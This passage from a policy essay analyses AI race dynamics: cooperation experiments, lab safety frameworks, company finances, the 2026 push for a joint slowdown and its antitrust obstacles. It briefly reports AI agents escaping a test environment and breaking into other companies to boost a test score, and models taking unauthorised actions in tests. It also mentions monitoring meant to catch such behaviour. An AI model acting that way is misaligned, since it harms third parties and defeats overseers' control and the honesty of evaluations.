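| $108 to $132 after the warning | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the improvement from three successful groups to seven could be due to chance, because there were so few groups. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this would have cost each member $22 of an initial $40.

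Safety tests of AI models would have to give this kind of warning. A test that shows a model is "getting closer" to a dangerous ability resembles the vague warning, which achieved almost nothing. Unlike the players, AI developers also don't know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes some studies in which groups did worse at cooperating when they didn't know the odds of each possible threshold, and others that found no significant difference.

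Developers and governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. The limit would be clear, but going slightly over it would not be certain to cause disaster, so fear alone would not be enough to make them comply. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties in such cases, such as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed.

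### Role-playing the AI race

Laboratory games leave out spies, elections, negotiations and surprises, many of which appear in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Players lead governments and AI companies, choose research and policies, and bargain with each other, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, draws lessons from 43 games played over four years.

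They report that races destabilised the simulated world and that good endings almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The game is more useful for exploring how a race might unfold than for estimating how likely that is. Its designers decided which technologies were possible, how dangerous they were and what each team wanted. If the rules reward speed, a race among the players mainly shows that they understood the rules. The lessons also depend on what the people who ran the sessions remembered and how they judged it, and no comparison group played under different incentives. Players face no real consequences for losing control of an imaginary AI, which may make them bolder than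 real leaders.

Role-play can nevertheless predict some real decisions well. Kesten Green (2002) gave people descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list. Those who acted out the conflicts picked the right outcome 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for people who used only their judgement. Green could check the answers because the conflicts had ended. Nobody can yet score *Intelligence Rising* this way, and its outcomes depend on technology as well as human behaviour.

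### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' answers and reasons between rounds. The panel of 272 AI experts from 37 countries took part between September and November 2025. They considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

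Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that these dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest falls for any risk.

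The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since a financial loss of over $100 billion would count, as would more than a million deaths. The experts were not a random sample. Some had volunteered, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the figures for competitive dynamics come from about 68 people, who may have chosen to study the subject because it worried them. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices.

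The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent is also a poor guide to what will happen. The lower figure applies only if companies and governments make the effort, and the usual worry about a race is that competition will prevent them. It is better read as an estimate of the risk that would remain if they had already overcome part of the problem.

Experts who know the industry may have noticed pressures that outsiders miss, but their agreement that racing is dangerous does not prove that it is. Many of them have read the same theories about races, and the Delphi method shows them each other's arguments. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

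### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought the pace was too fast. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

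*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans surveyed wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. About half wanted promoting innovation to be a high priority, and slightly fewer wanted this for competing with China. American voters are therefore unlikely to be the main force behind the race. But people may think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs or dislike data centres, and those who want a slower pace may change their minds if China does not slow down.

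Public opinion of AI differs greatly between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Neither survey included a question about whether AI was developing too fast. People can like AI products and still want companies to release them more carefully, so enthusiasm in China does not show that the Chinese public would oppose a joint slowdown.

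AI researchers were more divided than the American public when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. About 35 per cent said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38 per cent preferred faster progress. AI has advanced so much since then that their views may have changed.

Opinions are weak evidence about whether competition makes AI dangerous, but they can help show whether the competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In the most useful survey, the people who run AI companies and governments would say whether they would slow down if their rivals did, and how they think their rivals would answer.

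In a survey of 125 countries, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) found that 69 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average respondents thought only 43 per cent of others in their country would. If leaders in AI similarly underestimate how many of their peers would accept a slowdown, they could be racing even though most of them would accept one.

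## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Competition clearly affects the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic but does not fully determine it. Since 2025, each has stated in its safety policies that its precautions may depend on what rivals do. Both have also held back models or stopped training when no law required it.

### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one recalled that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released that April. When OpenAI revised its safety framework a few days later, The Decoder also mentioned reports of shorter safety reviews.

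The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert reviews.

Both explanations could be true. A small update needs less testing than a new model, and a computer can try more questions in a day than a person can in a month. But automated tests mainly find the dangers their designers thought of, and they might miss the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to notice. Competition may also be one reason OpenAI releases models so often. To find out how much the shorter tests miss, someone would have to run a short test and a long one on the same model.

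### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's voluntary plan for handling models that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

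That last promise limits how far standards could fall. If every developer adopted the clause and kept to it, each would stay at least slightly safer than the most careless one. Standards could still fall far if the most careless developer had almost no safeguards.

The clause also assumes, as arguments for racing often do, that a second dangerous system adds little risk once the first is available. This is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from another. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each new system is a separate chance for something to go wrong.

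Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new framework clearly better than the old one, but not much of a commitment, because it is too vague about how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework is still in use. OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach in a separate document published in May to meet new Californian and European rules.

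Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company replaced this with plans it would follow whatever others did, and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version on 2 December, says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem, since if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

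Some promises in the current policy depend on what competitors do. Most of these concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
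| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

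The second row describes how a player behaves in an assurance game. The last row describes the most dangerous situation in race models, and the policy leaves the decision in that situation to Anthropic's judgement.

Competition was only part of the explanation for the change. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Testing would be difficult even if Anthropic had no rivals. But Semafor quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition".

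Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but gave it credit for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them. Softer goals can still have some effect. Under the new policy, Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the system in October 2026. A goal like this is easier to meet than a promise to stop, because it takes some engineering time but doesn't reduce sales.

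### Revenue, spending and investors

Anthropic's finances show how expensive a promise to stop could be. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this change to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

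The larger pressure comes from future bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. The $895.4 billion alone equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments fall due over many years, but Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. Both depend on customers preferring its models to its rivals'. Signing such contracts therefore makes it more expensive for a company to slow down later.

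Anthropic could, however, pay for a costly delay. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October version of the prospectus showed that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, though that would cover only about a seventh of its commitments. The founders also hold special shares that let them largely control the company, so impatient shareholders could not easily replace them. Investors have influence mainly because the company will need more of their money.

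In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI, and that it will pace development only if the whole industry does. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these passages do not prove what Anthropic's leaders believe, though they show that the company has warned investors about its strategy.

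Anthropic's prospectus also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers normally charge careless companies more, which gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. If the warning is correct, insurance premiums cannot make AI developers pay for the worst risks they create.

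### Companies that held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company gave selected organisations a preview so that they could start fixing such flaws, and delayed the wider release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay lasted four months.

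Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the delay among the decisions that cost the company most. The cost is hard to see in its accounts because the delay began in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, though sales might have grown even faster without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced it to make several of them. For example, a company short of computing power may have commercial reasons not to sell an expensive model to everyone. OpenAI adopted a similar practice, and by September both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

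OpenAI paused at least some of its AI development after a security accident. On 21 July 2026, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, also from Axios, describes a narrower pause, covering parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

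OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a similar tool and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Anthropic also paused some training, but it did so after its own models had taken unauthorised actions in tests, so it was not simply following OpenAI. The pauses were limited, and by September OpenAI had released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

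The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had deliberately weakened its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous model had scored only 33, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. By early December the model led the field among those whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot did not lose its position by making the change. Public weights also weaken the safeguard, because other people can train the missing skills back in. It is not yet clear whether rivals will copy Moonshot.

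In the most recent case, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release does not necessarily stop a company from training models or using them internally. If the pause lasts while competitors keep releasing models, it will test Anthropic's willingness to lose customers far more than the Mythos delay did.

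These cases show that some restraint is possible under competition. They are weaker evidence against the race models, which predict that companies will take precautions that require little sacrifice. None of the completed cases required a company to give up its place among the leading developers.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could make the whole industry safer by building frontier models itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". The careful company shows that good practices are possible, and competition for employees, customers and public approval then pushes other companies to adopt them. Amodei says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

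His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He argues that the method works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but he also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

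There is some evidence for his view. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, though governments and rivals might have acted anyway. But companies may also copy each other's exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI allowed for weakening its safeguards in response to rivals, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment.

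Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change who led the field (Quartz, 2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true of a firm that is tied with a rival that never slows down, but not of a firm that is ahead. Being ahead therefore makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to use its lead to slow down.

### Critics and departing staff

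Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly supported him on the size of the danger, according to Axios. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and was not clearly on track to have one.

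In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a longtime critic of the AI race, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the situation that makes it seem necessary, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders have not met that duty. He adds that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon almost immediately denied this.

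The strategy also needs a lead large enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety research when it matters most. CA23 accepts, however, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success gives it more influence over policy.

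Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Anthropic's incentives. He points out that the company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive called for slower development, which can benefit whoever is leading. In November, a group quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

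The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated mission. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy had needed more flexibility. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the comment about second place. He answered with his own list, including the Mythos delay, strict biological safeguards, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and the dispute with the Pentagon.

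The two lists cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows what the industry would look like without Anthropic. The race models add another reason for doubt, since Tan's "saviour premium" tempts any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals to go first. When several developers believe this at once, at least some of them must be wrong.

### Telling competition from misjudgement

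Companies also make mistakes when they have no rivals, and executives may blame competition for decisions they wanted to make anyway. Timing can help show whether competition was the cause. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests competitive pressure. If tests were just as short when no rival was about to announce anything, bad planning would be a better explanation.

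Timing can be misleading evidence of a company's motives, though. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop, and later that month it first applied the standard to a model. The company may have weakened the standard to avoid delaying a release. Its stated reason was that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk, which could also be correct.

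The direction of companies' mistakes also helps show whether competition caused them. Ordinary uncertainty should sometimes make companies too careful, while competition should push them towards speed. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards, which counts against the idea that competition decides every doubtful case. A record of many such decisions, including those companies kept private, would be much better evidence than a few examples.

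What people inside the company knew also matters. Boeing's documents linked pressure over cost and training to particular decisions about the 737 MAX. Similar records could show whether OpenAI's staff had warned managers that the July test environment was insecure, and whether managers went ahead to save time. If no one had warned them, the escape looks more like an engineering mistake. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an outside evaluator misconfigured the test and left it connected to the internet, which could happen in a laboratory with no competitors.

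A company that is careless only because of competition should welcome rules that bind it and its rivals equally. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's safety law than the one that passed. Altman has spoken of a need to slow AI development. But Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores told his followers that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. If Bores is right, rivalry with other American companies cannot fully explain OpenAI's position, because the audits would have applied to them too. OpenAI could still have feared falling behind Chinese developers, to whom state laws hardly apply.

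## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

Between June and December 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies said publicly that development should slow down. Their statements were a promising start if the companies were in an assurance game, in which each would hold back once it trusted the others to do the same. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let in outside evaluators and Anthropic had delayed some of its own work, but the companies had announced no common limit on the speed of development. Two obstacles were competition and American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

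### From a conditional offer to public agreement

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of the company's research was already being done by AI. Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They wrote that if there were a way to check on other developers, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as the others near the frontier did so too.

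A joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and somebody would have to decide what would start and end it. Favaro and Clark took the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance with such an agreement. But they added that arrangements like the treaty took decades to build, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, published an analysis that called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race could not slow down.

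In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others will, but another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no single actor was willing to stop alone.

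On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he was alarmed by the July accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

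Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

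Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his response, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon's hostile editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) counted Google's AI laboratory among those that had joined Amodei. The laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google scientist who signed the July statement.

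President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage, and on 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy". His opposition mattered because Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

### What each of them promised

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and this time Anthropic slowed some of its own work. Parekh (2026) describes two measures in *AI*, a newsletter article that draws on a Reuters report. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

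| Date in 2026 | Who | What they promised | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same |
| July | Employees of several companies | Nothing, but they asked the government to act | |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI | To give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have | None |
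| September | Musk | Nothing beyond his agreement | |
| November | Anthropic | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay | None |

A real pause was the largest sacrifice on offer, but it depended on a condition that nobody could yet meet. The unconditional promises were much smaller, though the two companies began to keep them. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced agreements with several outside assessors in November.

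Public support for slowing down had not led to a slowdown before. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. No laboratory did, and less than four months later he announced his own AI company.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, a slowdown would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game the companies may need only reliable information about what the others are doing, which evaluators could supply.

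### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not break it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the legal risk grows once companies act together.

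Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less, bread becomes scarce and its price rises. Judges think such agreements are so likely to do harm that examining each one is a waste of time. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to develop and release fewer products.

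A court might still consider the reasons for an agreement. The Supreme Court did so in 1984 in a case about limits on televised college football, because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some things, but it struck down the limits.

The AI companies would then have to persuade the court that safety counts as a benefit, and an earlier ruling makes this difficult. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The argument against an AI race is similar, and the danger the engineers described resembles what happened at New York's emissions garages. The Supreme Court called the engineers' argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition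 is good for the public, and the Court would not exempt an industry because its members believed competition made their work dangerous.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But no developer can count on that. A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage, other customers can bring their own suits, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also discourage milder cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

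### The better the agreement, the greater the risk

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risks below follow his analysis, and the middle column applies the logic of the two-developer game.

| Arrangement | Could it hold back a company that wanted to race? | Antitrust risk |
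|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | No | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | To some extent | Intermediate |
| The companies sign a joint agreement with inspections and penalties | Probably, if the penalties are large enough | High |
| A law requires the pause | Yes, if the government enforces it | Very low |

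To make a pause last, companies have to commit themselves, tell each other when a model fails, allow checks and punish anyone who breaks the deal. These steps also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A contract with penalties large enough to deter racing would be the best evidence against the companies that signed it. The penalties might also fail to deter racing, because American courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law.

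Some lawyers see more room for cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that companies can do more safety work together through several existing routes than people arguing about a waiver tend to assume. But a lot of safety work, such as sharing test results, does not limit any company's output, so Miller could be right even if a joint slowdown is unlawful.

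When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a special exemption, they were wary (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most preferred guidance from the existing agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition, because the engineers' case arguably rules this out and the agencies lack the expertise. The Chamber published the answers without names or numbers, so they are better evidence of which arguments lawyers find persuasive than of how many lawyers hold each view.

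### The subscribers' lawsuit

A business review letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Four had already filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. Their alleged loss is that subscriptions are worth less if the models behind them improve more slowly (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

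The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The essay said that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the request for a waiver proves that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves they meant to go ahead.

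This may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not by itself a conspiracy, and that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. An executive who praises a rival's essay may only be stating an opinion. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, though companies can work together for weeks on evaluators or security without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. To collect damages, the subscribers must also show a loss, which will be hard if AI has been improving as fast as Amodei says.

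They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. American courts have long protected competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition. The July statement asked for government help and promised nothing, so it was much safer legally than the September exchange.

The case was only eleven weeks old in early December, and antitrust class actions often take years, so developers will probably have to decide about several more generations of models before the courts rule on whether a joint slowdown is lawful. If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, it would harm coordination more than a ban on formal contracts would, because announcements of willingness to slow down could become evidence of a conspiracy. In an assurance game, such announcements are sometimes enough to get rivals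 to restrain themselves.

### The charge that incumbents want protection

Many critics think the companies deserve this suspicion. Safety rules add fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can bear more easily than a new one, so the rules can act as a barrier to competitors. People around President Trump have long accused Anthropic of trying to create such a barrier. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

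The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the charge to Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares him to a maker of patented drugs who designs the approval process for generics and makes it so expensive that they never reach the market. The generics stand for AI models whose weights anyone can download.

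Critics on the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) says Trump is foolish to claim that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The timing also looks bad. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the June essay came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

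The companies' lobbying gives the critics more evidence. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that powerful AI models should require a licence. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from frontier developers. OpenAI argued that the rules should be federal, a reasonable position but an easy one to take when Congress is unlikely to pass any. Anthropic first asked for weaker provisions. After obtaining several, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

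Amodei answered the charge in August, a few weeks before his essay, saying that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). His November essay gives this some support. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company that wanted only to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points.

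The best way to test the charge is to look at whom a rule would restrict. A power to block models could hurt small developers and those who publish their models' weights, so the comparison with generic drugs has some force. A limit on how quickly the most advanced models may help build their successors would mainly slow the leaders and let others catch up, so it would be an odd way to keep competitors out. A joint slowdown without any public rule is the most suspicious version, because the leaders could spend less on research while their customers kept paying the same price.

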